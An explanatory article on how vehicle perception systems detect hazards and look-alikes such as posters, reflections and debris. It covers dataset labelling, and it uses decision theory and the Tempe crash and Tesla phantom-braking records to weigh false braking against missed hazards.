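# Real Hazards and Look-Alikes: How Vehicle Perception Is Tested Before It Is Trusted to Brake

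## How a car decides to brake for something it sees

In automated braking, a vehicle's own sensors and software slow or stop it without the driver pressing the pedal. Suppose a car is travelling down a residential street at 30 mph (48 km/h) on a windy day, and a sheet of paper with a photograph of a child on it blows off the pavement and across the lane. A human driver would see that it is litter, but the car has only sensor measurements, which a chain of programs turns into a decision to brake or carry on. A detector looks for objects in the camera image and scores them, and a tracker follows them over several frames. Further programs add data from the other sensors, predict whether a collision is coming and, if so, apply the brakes.

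Manufacturers publish little about how their own systems carry out these steps. One of the more detailed public accounts comes from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, which examined an Uber test vehicle after it struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The vehicle's system was a prototype and is now old, but it included all of these steps, and the investigators recorded the output of each.

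### What the sensors measure

A camera records how much light of each colour reaches each pixel. Of the three main sensors, only the camera can capture the text on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. A single image contains no distances, so a small object nearby and a large one far away can look the same. For example, a child 1.1 metres tall standing 30 metres away takes up as much of the image's height as a 28-centimetre picture of a child about 7.6 metres away. Software can estimate distance by comparing images from two cameras or successive frames. The Uber vehicle had eleven cameras, including a forward-facing pair for this purpose.

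Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The Uber vehicle had one unit on the roof, with a range of over 100 metres in every direction. py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset*, the documentation for a public collection of driving data, lists six values for each lidar return: range, intensity, elongation (how far the returning pulse has stretched) and three coordinates of position. It does not list colour or object class. The blowing paper would produce a small, flat patch of points at a definite distance. Those points would show that something is there and roughly how big it is, but not what is printed on it or whether it is paper or plywood.

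Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and relative speed from their reflections. The eight radars on the Uber vehicle could detect objects up to 180 metres ahead with a narrow beam, or 65 metres with a wide one. Radar measures shape only coarsely, and a dry sheet of paper reflects so little radio energy that radar may not detect it. A person also reflects much less than a car, so an empty radar reading is weak evidence that the lane is clear.

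Weather affects lidar and cameras differently. In heavy rain, water droplets interfere with lidar, while sun glare overexposes cameras and fog reduces their visibility, according to *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST.

### Why the photograph looks like a child

The camera image goes to the detector, a trained model that draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It is trained on images in which people have already drawn the boxes. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical collection of over 47,300 images from 31 European cities, with more than 238,200 people marked by hand. Training adjusts the model until its own boxes match the human ones. In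 the process, the model learns visual patterns that go with the label "pedestrian", such as the outline of a head above shoulders, the proportions of a body, or the colours and edges of clothing.

The model learns to recognise children from patterns of pixels, and a good photograph of a child reproduces much the same patterns. Training does not by itself teach the model to distinguish a real child from a printed one. The model could learn to use clues such as a white margin or a curling edge, but only if the training data contain depictions and the training penalises it for treating them as people.

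Many collections do not do this. For *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) asked annotators to search each image for "fake humans", including people on posters, statues, mannequins and reflections, and to mark them as regions to ignore. Training left those regions out of the background examples that teach a detector what is not a person, and scoring did not count detections there as mistakes. Braun and colleagues instead gave depictions and reflections their own class and counted any confusion with real pedestrians as an error. Depictions and reflections, along with clothes, were among the main sources of false detections by their best all-round detector.

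General-purpose image collections use an extra label to separate depictions from real objects. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports that 5.45% of the boxes in the training set of Google's Open Images are marked as a "depiction". *Data Cards* (2022) reproduces the definition from a later subset: the object is "a depiction and not a real physical instance". Because this mark is separate from the class label, a developer who trains on the classes alone teaches the detector to find real and depicted people alike. Annotators also make mistakes. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, shows figures on posters and reflections on car bodies that were labeled as a distant group of people.

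The confidence score measures how strongly the pixels match a class, so a sharp, well-lit photograph of a child may score higher than a real child in shadow. The system then discards any detection that scores below a set threshold. Vassilev and colleagues used a threshold of 0.20 in their work with stop signs, and they warn that this value suited their scenario and is not a general safety benchmark.

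### From a detection to the brakes

A detection in a single frame is weak evidence, so a tracker links the boxes from frame to frame and works out where each object is heading. It also keeps track of an object when the detector briefly misses it. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses then lead to a crash with the stopped car ahead. At 20 frames a second, the rate of the camera that Braun and colleagues used, nine frames last 0.45 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 6 metres. Tolerating missed detections protects a child who disappears briefly behind a lamp post, but it can also make the tracker treat a tumbling sheet of paper as one continuous pedestrian, even if the picture of a person on it faces the camera in only some frames.

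Sensor fusion combines the track with the lidar and radar data. In the case of the paper, the camera system classifies it as a child, the lidar detects a small flat object, and the radar may detect nothing. Systems resolve such conflicts differently. The Uber system ranked its sensors by priority and gave more weight to recent observations.

Next the software predicts where the object will go, and the prediction depends heavily on the object's class. The Uber system expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It treated an object classified as "other" as stationary, and as an obstacle only if it lay directly in the car's path. It could use a pedestrian's measured movement to predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, but only if the classification stayed the same. If such a system classifies the blowing paper as a pedestrian, it treats the paper's sideways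 drift as a child crossing the road, whereas the same drift in an "other" object may have no effect until the object is in front of the bumper.

This step failed in Tempe. The radar detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the lidar classification changed repeatedly between "other", vehicle and bicycle. Each change erased the record of her earlier positions, so the software kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The system tracked her throughout and had reported no sensor failure.

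The last step compares the distance to the object with the distance the car needs to stop. Vassilev and colleagues use a simple formula for a comfortable stop, in metres:

stopping distance = (s × r) / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction between tyre and road. At 30 mph with a reaction time of one second, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and about 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). A car that first detects a child 25 metres ahead on a dry road therefore has no time to collect more frames if it is to stop comfortably, and must either brake harder or start braking sooner.

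A correct prediction does not guarantee a brake command either. Because Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, they had programmed the system to delay braking for one second whenever a situation called for emergency braking. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. In Tempe, hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber later changed both the way the system handled tracking history and its rule against braking hard only to make a crash less severe.

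Some newer designs replace much of this chain with a single trained model that turns camera images into driving actions. Such a model can still fail to react to a hazard that is recognisable in the images. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserted pedestrians and cars directly into the vehicle's path in real camera images. An ordinary detector recognised almost all of them with a score of at least 0.5, yet the driving models failed to brake for such hazards. The models that work from a single frame also failed to brake for real stationary vehicles.

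### Two errors, and who can correct them

The chain can fail in two ways. False braking, which drivers call phantom braking, is braking when nothing ahead calls for it, as when the car stops for the paper. A missed hazard is a real hazard that the system fails to detect or dismisses, as when it mistakes a child for paper. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) illustrates both with recorded street scenes. In one, the first pass of the perception software overlooks a car parked partly in the lane with a person standing at its open boot, and the planned action is to maintain speed. In another, the software draws a single oversized box around several distant vehicles, and the planned action is to brake hard. Either error can injure someone, and the harm depends partly on whether a person is able to correct it.

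Three kinds of system brake by themselves, and they differ most on this point. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) monitors the road while a person drives, and applies the brakes when it calculates that a collision is imminent. If it misses a hazard, the driver is already watching the road and can brake. If it brakes for nothing, the driver can usually override it with the accelerator, though the car may be partway through a sharp stop by then. In the United States, manufacturers have met a voluntary pledge to fit AEB to nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurers' road-safety institute, IIHS. A federal standard, set out in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), will require AEB on all new light vehicles,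 including a version that brakes for pedestrians. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the regulator, NHTSA, now proposes to move the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, saying the technology has progressed less than expected.

Cruise control within a driver assistance package holds a set speed and a gap to the vehicle in front, and often works alongside automatic steering. It brakes routinely and usually gently. Such packages are Level 2 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of automation. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that at this level the driver must take over when needed. The driver can correct both errors with the pedals, but only by paying attention to a task the car is performing. The operator of the Uber vehicle had the same supervisory job. She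 looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up only about one second before it. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance could not help because it switched off whenever Uber was testing its own system.

When a driverless system (Level 4 or 5) makes a mistake, it has to correct it itself, using another sensor or a later frame, because passengers are not watching the road and remote staff can hardly step in within a second or two. Passengers may soon not have a brake pedal either. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a US proposal of June 2026 to drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars. Braun and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a driver assistance system that detects about 90% of people is acceptable as long as its false alarm rate is essentially zero, but that detection has to be far better when there is no driver.

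### The operational design domain

Developers limit the conditions in which a system has to get these decisions right. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light in which a driving system is designed to work. Uber's test vehicles in Tempe could drive themselves only on routes the company had mapped in advance, off the highways, at up to 45 mph, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software would not engage outside the mapped routes, but the human operators had to judge the weather. AEB also has limits. According to Perez, the speeds in the proposed US rule are up to 90 mph for a collision with a moving vehicle ahead and up to 45 mph for one with a pedestrian.

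A domain of this kind describes surroundings and does not list the objects that may appear in them, so the car can still meet a blowing sheet of paper, or a real hazard that the software handles badly, while inside it. Uber's domain had no restriction on light, and the Tempe crash happened at night on a dry, mapped road with street lighting, at a speed within the domain's limit.

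## What makes something a hazard and not a look-alike

A hazard is something physically in the vehicle's path, or about to be, that would cause harm if the vehicle struck it. The definition doesn't depend on how the thing looks or how a detector classifies it. The pedestrian in Tempe was a hazard the whole time Uber's software was switching her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". A photograph of a child on a loose sheet of paper is not a hazard, even if the detector gives it a score of 0.99.

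A collision can harm whatever the car hits or the people in and around the car. A child is a hazard mainly for the first reason and a concrete block for the second, which depends mostly on the object's weight and stiffness. In practice, nearly all hazards are either alive or solid and heavy. For example, a sheet of A4 office paper weighs about 5 grams, and hitting it at 30 mph involves about 0.4 joules of energy, roughly what a golf ball gains in a one-metre fall. Hitting a 6-kilogram sheet of plywood at the same speed involves about 540 joules.

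A hazard also has to be in the vehicle's way. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* classes a fallen tree as an obstacle because of where it lies, since trees are a familiar part of the roadside. The same survey shows a frame from the Caltech pedestrian dataset in which annotators labelled someone in an enclosed walkway above the street as an ordinary person. The label is accurate, but no car on the road below could hit that person.

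The words "about to be" require a prediction. A child on the pavement is a hazard if she is going to step out, which a single image cannot establish. Two datasets in the survey address this. JAAD, a set of 346 video clips filmed from cars, separates pedestrians who matter to the driver from bystanders who are unlikely to affect the vehicle. PIE, filmed in Toronto, records the intention to cross separately from the act of crossing. The designer of a simulated scenario knows what will happen in it, but RiskBench, with 6,916 such scenarios, marks only one preselected risk in each, and the survey shows a frame in which closer pedestrians are unmarked. Most datasets instead label objects by type and leave later software to determine which are hazards.

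### Kinds of look-alike

A look-alike resembles a hazard or a traffic sign to the perception system, but the vehicle doesn't need to react to it. Look-alikes differ in what is physically there.

Depictions are the best-documented look-alikes. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) shows one well-known detector marking the people on a billboard as pedestrians, and another doing the same with a person in a bus advertisement. Although the picture is harmless, the object carrying it may be a hazard, and a car about to hit the bus still has to brake.

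A projection is a picture made of light and has no substance. When Nassi and colleagues projected traffic signs onto the leaves of a tree, the Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-warning device, detected them as real signs. A shadow has no substance either, but it can create an edge or outline on the road that appears in the camera image.

Reflections show a real person in the wrong place, and they can mislead human annotators as well as detectors. *ZIP* (2025), which presents a model for counting people in crowds, describes a street scene in which annotators labelled pedestrians' reflections on a glass facade as real heads, for a total of 439. The model left out the reflections and counted 272. In another image, the annotators left out a lifelike audience on a large screen, but the model counted it. Unlike a poster, a reflection is evidence that a real person is present, possibly just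 outside the camera's view.

Light debris, such as paper or an empty plastic bag, is really there, and it is harmless only because it weighs so little.

A false sensor return indicates an object where there is none. Raindrops can cause such returns in lidar. An attacker can also cause misleading readings. Nassi and colleagues cite earlier work in which interference with a Tesla's radar and ultrasonic sensors made the car misjudge its distance from nearby obstacles. Detectors make a comparable error when they draw a box around nothing in particular. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) calls these boxes "ghost detections" and argues that they disrupt a driving system more than misplaced boxes around a real crowd.

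Some look-alikes are solid, heavy objects that are harmless because of where they stand. Kozlov and Osokin (2018), in *Development of Real-time ADAS Object Detector for Deployment on CPU*, found that poles and tree trunks were typical false alarms for a pedestrian detector, which often reported them with high confidence. Software that classifies a pole at the kerb as a pedestrian may predict that it will step into the road.

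A hazard can also look harmless. A detector may correctly recognise the fallen tree as vegetation, a class that rarely calls for braking. A pothole may appear in a camera image as little more than a dark patch, much like a shadow, yet it can damage a wheel or throw a cyclist. It is also an exception to the rule of thumb about solid, heavy or living things, because the harm comes from missing road. RDD2022, one of the datasets built specifically for road damage, contains 47,420 road images from six countries, with cracks and potholes marked in the training images.

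### Cases that test the definition

Suppose there is a real child behind the sheet of paper with the photograph on it. If a 28-centimetre picture 7.6 metres from the camera lines up with a 1.1-metre child 30 metres away, the sheet can hide the child completely. A comfortable stop from 30 mph on a dry road takes about 26 metres, which leaves the car 4 metres, or 0.3 seconds, to start braking. A system that correctly identifies the paper has therefore not established that the lane is clear, because the camera has no evidence either way about the part of the lane behind the paper.

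A life-size photograph of a person, mounted on heavy board, is both a depiction and a hazard, and the car should brake for it because of the board. If the detector mistakes it for a pedestrian, the car may well brake, but the software could also predict that the board will move out of the way. A rule that cancelled braking for anything the system recognised as a picture would be more dangerous, because the car would hit the board at full speed. A depiction therefore counts as a look-alike only when nothing harmful is attached to it. Conversely, the soft mannequins that engineers build for braking tests are harmless, but the car is supposed to brake for them.

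The third case is a closed rubbish bag lying in the lane. It might contain crumpled packaging or broken concrete, and its outline could be the same either way. The bag is a hazard under the definition if its contents would do harm, but neither the camera nor a person looking at the image can see them. The system has to act on an estimate of how likely the bag is to be heavy, and on how bad each mistake would be.

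### Instructions need a different test

A car reacts to a stop sign because the sign carries an instruction, which the car must obey even if the sign is well clear of its path. Evidence that an object is solid helps separate a child from a photograph of a child, but it is of little use here because a genuine stop sign is itself a flat picture, usually on sheet metal. The sign matters only if someone with the authority to direct traffic on that road put it there and it applies to the vehicle now.

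Nassi and colleagues describe two incidents in which a Tesla reacted to something that had no authority over traffic. In one, the car mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a stop. In the other, the car mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and tried to slow down. The restaurant sign was a real, solid object, physically much like a traffic sign, so even a perfect measurement of its distance and shape would not have revealed the mistake.

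Advertisements can also be mistaken for road signs. In one test, Nassi and colleagues fixed a printed lottery advertisement to the back of a car, and the Mobileye device behind it read two of the winning numbers as speed limits. The researchers had changed one of them from 35 to 30, but the other, a 50, was in the original advertisement, so a poster can contain a false speed limit without anyone having tampered with it. From their tests with wrongly coloured signs and signs projected onto leaves, the researchers concluded that the device classified signs by shape and ignored colour and surroundings, although surroundings are a large part of the evidence that a sign has authority. The device only warns the driver and was on sale by 2022, so the finding may not hold for newer systems.

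A car doesn't have to obey a stop sign printed on a T-shirt, but the person wearing the shirt may still be a hazard. The car must brake if she is walking across the lane, whatever is on her shirt, and should carry on if she is standing on the pavement and staying there. Software that reacts to the printed sign will stop in both situations, so testers can see the error only when she stays on the pavement.

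A crossing guard's sign may have the same shape, colour and lettering, and it does have authority. It is hand-held and moves, so a rule that rejected every sign not fixed to a post would wrongly reject it. Its authority depends on the guard's role and on what she is doing with the sign. When she lowers it and steps back to the kerb, the instruction ends, although the sign looks the same. While she stands in the road, she is also a hazard herself, so the car has two independent reasons to stop. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* lists traffic police gestures and the colour of a traffic light among the things that demand attention because of their current state.

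### How datasets label depictions

How a dataset labels depictions of people affects both what detectors learn and how they score. Two pedestrian datasets named in the survey, CityPersons by Zhang and colleagues and NightOwls, mark pictures of people as "ignore". NightOwls, which contains 279,000 night-time images from seven cities in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, also applies the label to statues and dense crowds. EuroCity Persons is stricter and counts it as an error when a detector mistakes a depiction for a person.

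General-purpose collections vary more. In *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014), eight workers examined each image, and a category counted as present if any one of them marked it. Workers at a later stage could reject a mistaken label. The stages described in the paper include no rule for depictions, so whether a figure on a poster was labelled a "person" probably depended on the individual workers. *TIDE* (2020), which presents a tool for analysing detector errors, reports that bad annotations caused 50 of the 100 most confident cases in which one detector seemed to have mistaken COCO's background for an object. Some were oversights, but others raised questions the dataset had left open, such as whether a mannequin counts as a person or a reflection counts as the object reflected.

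Open Images asks annotators to mark depictions, and *The Open Images Dataset V4* gives cartoons, drawings and statues as examples. The mark records whether something is a representation, not whether a car could safely hit it, so a cartoon on a sheet of paper and a bronze statue get the same mark. The "fake humans" of CityPersons also include both posters and statues. If a developer trained a car to ignore everything with such a label, it would ignore solid objects such as statues.

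Finer labels can be inexpensive. *Wake Vision* (2024), a dataset for detecting people with small, low-power devices, gave labellers one option for a picture of a picture or a reflection and another for a depiction such as a sculpture or painting. Relabelling the validation and test sets with this menu cost ten cents an image, or about $7,090 in total. The menu still groups sculptures with paintings, and none of these schemes records whether the object is solid or heavy.

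### What an "ignore" label does to a score

Two numbers usually describe a pedestrian detector. The miss rate is the share of labelled pedestrians that it fails to find, and the other is the number of false detections per image:

miss rate = missed pedestrians / all labelled pedestrians

false positives per image = false detections / number of images

An "ignore" label removes a region from both calculations. A detector loses no points for marking a poster there as a person and gains none for correctly passing over it. The illustrative numbers below compare two detectors on 1,000 images containing 2,000 real pedestrians and 100 people on posters. Both detectors find 1,800 of the real pedestrians and make 50 unrelated false detections. Detector A also marks 80 of the poster figures as people, while Detector B marks none.

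| Label on the posters | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| "Ignore" | 10.0% missed, 0.05 false positives per image | 10.0% missed, 0.05 false positives per image |
| Separate class, confusion counts as an error | 10.0% missed, 0.13 false positives per image | 10.0% missed, 0.05 false positives per image |
| "Person" | 10.5% missed, 0.05 false positives per image | 14.3% missed, 0.05 false positives per image |

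The two detectors tie when the posters are labelled "ignore". If the posters are carelessly labelled as people, Detector B scores worse, even though it would cause less false braking.

The label can also hide missed hazards. In the EuroCity Persons benchmark, Braun and colleagues treat people who are sitting, lying down or behind glass as ignore regions, so a detector that misses a person lying in the road is not penalized. Some poster figures are also mislabelled as distant groups of people. If the scoring ignores these as it ignores other groups that annotators could not separate, a detector can mistake those posters for people without penalty, even on this stricter benchmark.

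Ignore regions make sense for a blurred crowd, which contains real people without individual boxes. Using the crowd as background would train the detector to treat people as background. When Braun and colleagues trained a detector without special handling for such regions, its miss rate, averaged over nine false-alarm levels between 0.01 and 1 per image, rose from 9.4% to 10.9%. But ignoring a poster during training removes an example of something that resembles a person and is not one.

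Raising the confidence threshold removes weak detections first. Braun and colleagues found that as the threshold rose, depictions and reflections made up a growing share of the remaining false detections. A driver assistance system needs a false alarm rate close to zero, so it has to use high thresholds, where these errors are most prominent. Developers cannot expect to solve the problem by raising the threshold alone, at least with detectors like the 2018 model in that experiment.

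Training on look-alikes can help a detector distinguish them from people. Kozlov and Osokin collected frames that contained poles, tree trunks and similar objects but no people, and kept those in which their detector reported a false pedestrian with a confidence above 0.3. They then continued training the detector with these frames included. At 0.1 false positives per image, the miss rate fell from 0.24 to 0.14. The added training lowered the detector's confidence in the false pedestrians but did not eliminate them. Posters may be harder to suppress than poles, because a good photograph of a person contains many more of the features the detector uses to recognize people.

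Labelling look-alikes as people, by contrast, makes a detector worse. In another experiment, Braun and colleagues added 11,000 high-scoring false detections to the training set, labelled as pedestrians. These equalled 10% of the real pedestrians in the set, and the average miss rate rose from 9.4% to 12.7%. When false boxes were added at random places instead, the rate reached only 9.9%, even with about half as many false boxes as real pedestrians. A few thousand posters labelled as people may therefore do more harm than a larger number of boxes placed carelessly on walls and sky.

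Sometimes annotators cannot agree on whether they are looking at a person. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, measure this disagreement from answers to the question of whether an object is a human being:

ambiguity = 1 − (1 − u/n) × 2 × |y/(n − u) − 1/2|

Here n is the number of annotators, y is the number who answer yes and u is the number who cannot tell. The result is 0 if everyone gives the same definite answer and 1 if the definite answers split evenly or nobody can tell. For example, six yes answers, two no answers and two "cannot tell" answers give 0.6. Schwirten and colleagues used a model to estimate these answers for the EuroCity images and removed training examples that scored 0.65 or more. The retrained detector made fewer false detections and missed only slightly more people overall, but it did worse on people who were largely hidden. Many of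 the ambiguous examples were real pedestrians behind parked cars and other obstacles. Removing them reduces false detections partly by discarding examples that help the detector avoid missing people.

Real objects that annotators overlooked can also inflate the count of false detections. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had experts check samples from four widely used datasets. The original labels omitted 13.1% of the visible objects in COCO and 41.5% in KITTI, a driving dataset. The KITTI figure includes objects in areas that the original annotators deliberately left out. A detector that finds an unlabelled pedestrian may receive the same penalty as one that mistakes a poster for a person. When Penquitt and colleagues scored detectors against more complete labels, the scores changed but the ranking stayed largely the same. These benchmarks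 are therefore more reliable for choosing between detectors than for estimating how often a detector will mistake a look-alike for a person.

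## Why false braking and missed hazards must be weighed together

Lowering a detector's confidence threshold makes it miss fewer people but raise more false alarms. For a given detector and set of sensors, developers who set the threshold are therefore deciding how many false stops to accept to avoid one missed hazard, even if they never state that number. They can use elementary decision theory to make this choice. US investigations of Tesla, Honda and Uber vehicles give some idea of the harm each kind of error causes in practice.

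### A rule for when to brake

Suppose the car has detected something ahead, and the probability that it is a real hazard is p. Let C_miss be the harm if the car hits a real hazard and C_false the harm if it brakes for nothing, both in the same units. Assume for now that braking always prevents the collision and that a necessary stop causes no harm.

If the car carries on, the expected harm is p × C_miss. If it brakes, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_false. Braking is the better choice when

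p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false stop, the threshold for braking is a 1/101 chance of a real hazard, or about 1%. The car should then brake for the blowing paper if there is a 2% chance that it is a child, even though 49 out of 50 such stops would be false. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, the threshold is about 9%, and a 2% chance is not enough.

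The probability p that an object is real can differ greatly from the detector's confidence score. A detector can give a photograph of a child a score of 0.99 when there is almost no chance that a real child is there, so a 1% threshold for p does not mean braking at a score of 0.01. To estimate p, developers have to find out how often objects with similar scores, lidar points and radar readings turned out to be real, but they have few recorded emergencies to learn from.

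The harm from a false stop or a missed hazard depends on the situation. A false stop may only jolt the passengers on an empty road, but one in front of a lorry on a wet road could cause a collision. If C_false is ten times smaller on an empty road, the threshold in the example falls from about 1% to about 0.1%. A car with rear-facing sensors, like Uber's, could take the traffic behind it into account.

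The harm from a miss depends on whether someone else can brake. If an attentive driver would prevent nine out of ten of the collisions that the system fails to prevent, the average harm from a miss falls from 100 to 10, and the threshold rises from about 1% to about 9%. This fits the view of Braun and colleagues that a driver assistance system can acceptably miss about a tenth of people if it almost never raises a false alarm. A driverless car has no driver to brake, so its threshold stays at about 1%.

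Braking may also come too late to prevent all the harm. If braking prevents only a fraction a of the harm, the threshold becomes C_false / (C_false + a × C_miss). When braking prevents half the harm, the threshold in the example rises only from about 1% to about 2%, so a car that is fairly sure a person is ahead should brake hard even if it cannot stop in time. Uber's system did not brake hard when a collision was unavoidable, which is equivalent to assuming that braking would prevent none of the harm (a = 0).

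### Why most emergency stops can be false

Real emergencies are much rarer than look-alikes. Suppose a car meets one real emergency and 10,000 look-alikes in 100,000 miles. If it brakes for the emergency and correctly ignores 99.9% of the look-alikes, it still makes ten false stops for each necessary one. A driver who covers 10,000 miles a year would experience a false stop about once a year and a necessary one about once a decade.

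The same result follows from the odds. Before the system examines an object, the odds of a real emergency are 1 to 10,000. The system is 1,000 times as likely to brake for a real emergency as for a look-alike, so when it brakes the odds are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false stop, this is well above the 1% threshold. Ten false stops cause 10 units of harm and the one necessary stop prevents 100, so the system is worth having even though it is usually wrong when it brakes. If a miss were only 10 times as harmful, the harm prevented would equal the harm caused.

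The next illustration compares three settings of the same system over 100,000 miles, with one false stop counted as one unit of harm.

| Setting | False stops | Chance of missing the real emergency | Expected harm if a miss costs 100 | Expected harm if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 10 | 1% | 11 | 20 |
| Intermediate | 1 | 5% | 6 | 51 |
| Strict | 0.1 | 20% | 20.1 | 200.1 |

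The intermediate setting does the least harm if a miss counts as 100 units of harm, and the sensitive setting does the least if a miss counts as 1,000. A developer who looked only at false stops would choose the strict setting, which does the most harm in both cases, while one who looked only at misses would choose the sensitive setting even when a miss counts as 100 units and the intermediate setting would do less harm.

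Better perception can reduce both errors. If a miss counts as 100 units of harm, a system that braked for only one look-alike per 100,000 miles and had a 1% chance of missing the emergency would have an expected harm of 2 units. None of the three settings comes close to that, because moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other.

### What waiting for more evidence costs

A few more camera frames might show the edge of the paper curling, but the car keeps moving while it collects them. Vassilev and colleagues' stopping-distance formula gives 25.84 metres on dry asphalt and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt for a comfortable stop from 30 mph with a one-second reaction.

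The vehicle travels about 13.4 metres during the reaction time on either surface. Braking takes another 12.4 metres on the dry road and 37.3 metres on the wet one. Reaction distance grows in proportion to speed, and braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 70 mph the total is about 99 metres on the dry road and 234 metres on the wet one.

Automated vehicles need time to react too. Vassilev and colleagues cite typical reaction times of 0.5 to 2 seconds for human drivers. For automated test cars run by Google and Mercedes-Benz in California, they cite averages of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds. The test-car figures are old, since Google's project became Waymo in 2016, and newer systems may be faster. Any deliberate wait adds to the system's reaction time.

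In another 0.4 seconds of waiting, or eight frames at 20 frames a second, a car travels about 5.4 metres at 30 mph and 12.5 metres at 70 mph. The delay may do no harm. A car that first detects an object 60 metres ahead on a dry road at 30 mph has about 34 metres to spare before it must begin a comfortable stop, so it has 2.5 seconds to collect evidence.

When there is no spare distance, a short delay does more harm than 5.4 metres might suggest, because a car that brakes steadily loses much of its speed in the last few metres. Suppose a car brakes at 7 m/s², the limit that Uber set for its test vehicles. From 30 mph it stops in about 12.8 metres. If it starts braking 0.4 seconds late, its speed at the point where it would otherwise have stopped is

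speed = √(2 × deceleration × initial speed × delay)

with speeds in metres per second. The result is 8.7 m/s, or about 19 mph. From 70 mph, the same delay leaves the car travelling at about 30 mph. A near miss becomes a serious collision.

The decision rule can also be used to decide whether the car should wait for more evidence before braking. In the earlier case, the probability of a real hazard is about 9% and a miss causes 100 units of harm. Braking immediately has an expected harm of about 0.9 units, because the stop may be unnecessary. If waiting would remove all doubt but add 30 units of harm when the hazard is real, its expected harm is about 2.7 units, so the car should brake at once. If waiting would add only 5 units, its expected harm is about 0.5 units and the car should wait, so no fixed delay can be right in both cases.

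### Slowing gently while the evidence comes in

A car can also slow gently while it collects more evidence, then either brake hard or speed up again. Suppose it is travelling at 30 mph and slows at 2 m/s² for one second, losing about 4.5 mph. If the object is a child, the car then brakes at 7 m/s² and stops about 21.7 metres from where it first detected her. It would need 26.3 metres if it held its speed for that second before braking hard, and 12.8 metres if it braked hard immediately. Gentle slowing therefore avoids about a third of the extra distance that waiting at full speed adds. If the object is paper, the passengers have felt a mild slowdown and the driver behind has seen the brake lights come on.

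A mistaken gentle slowdown does less harm than a mistaken hard stop, so a car can reasonably begin slowing gently at a lower probability of a real hazard. But real hazards are rare, which limits how low that probability can be set. If the car slowed for all 10,000 look-alikes in the earlier illustration, it would do so every ten miles, and drivers might well switch the system off. A mistaken slowdown is also less likely to be harmless on a motorway, where the car is often followed closely, than on a quiet street.

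Gentle slowing has to start early to help much. The gradual slowdown in Tempe was due to begin only 0.2 seconds before impact, when it could make almost no difference.

### The argument for being "better safe than sorry"

The argument that a car should brake whenever it is in doubt has four premises: a false stop does little harm; a missed hazard does far more; a car that brakes more readily will hit fewer people; and extra false stops do not make the system worse in other ways. The records of the Tesla, Honda and Uber investigations support some of these premises better than others.

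### Does a false stop do little harm?

The largest public collection of reports supports this premise, at least for one kind of false braking. In February 2022, the US regulator opened an inquiry into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y after 354 complaints in nine months (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). When it closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, the total had reached about 25,900 reports and the inquiry covered 695,000 cars (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over 1 to 3 seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many said it happened in sunshine with shadows on the road.

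NHTSA found no collisions. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. The agency closed the inquiry, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said that closing it did not rule out a safety defect.

The inquiry concerned cruise control, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving packages, not AEB, which runs separately and sounds a warning when it intervenes. Not all the slowdowns were mild. Losing 10 mph over 3 seconds is a deceleration of about 1.5 m/s², which is ordinary braking, but losing 20 mph in one second would be about 9 m/s², roughly the maximum police calculated for Uber's vehicle on the road in Tempe.

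A calculation helps explain why these slowdowns might cause few collisions. If the driver behind copies the slowdown exactly but starts 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by 1.5 seconds. For a 20 mph drop, that is about 13 metres. At 70 mph, a driver only one second behind has a gap of about 31 metres. If the car in front instead brakes from 70 mph to a stop, the same driver would need a gap of about 47 metres, and so would hit it.

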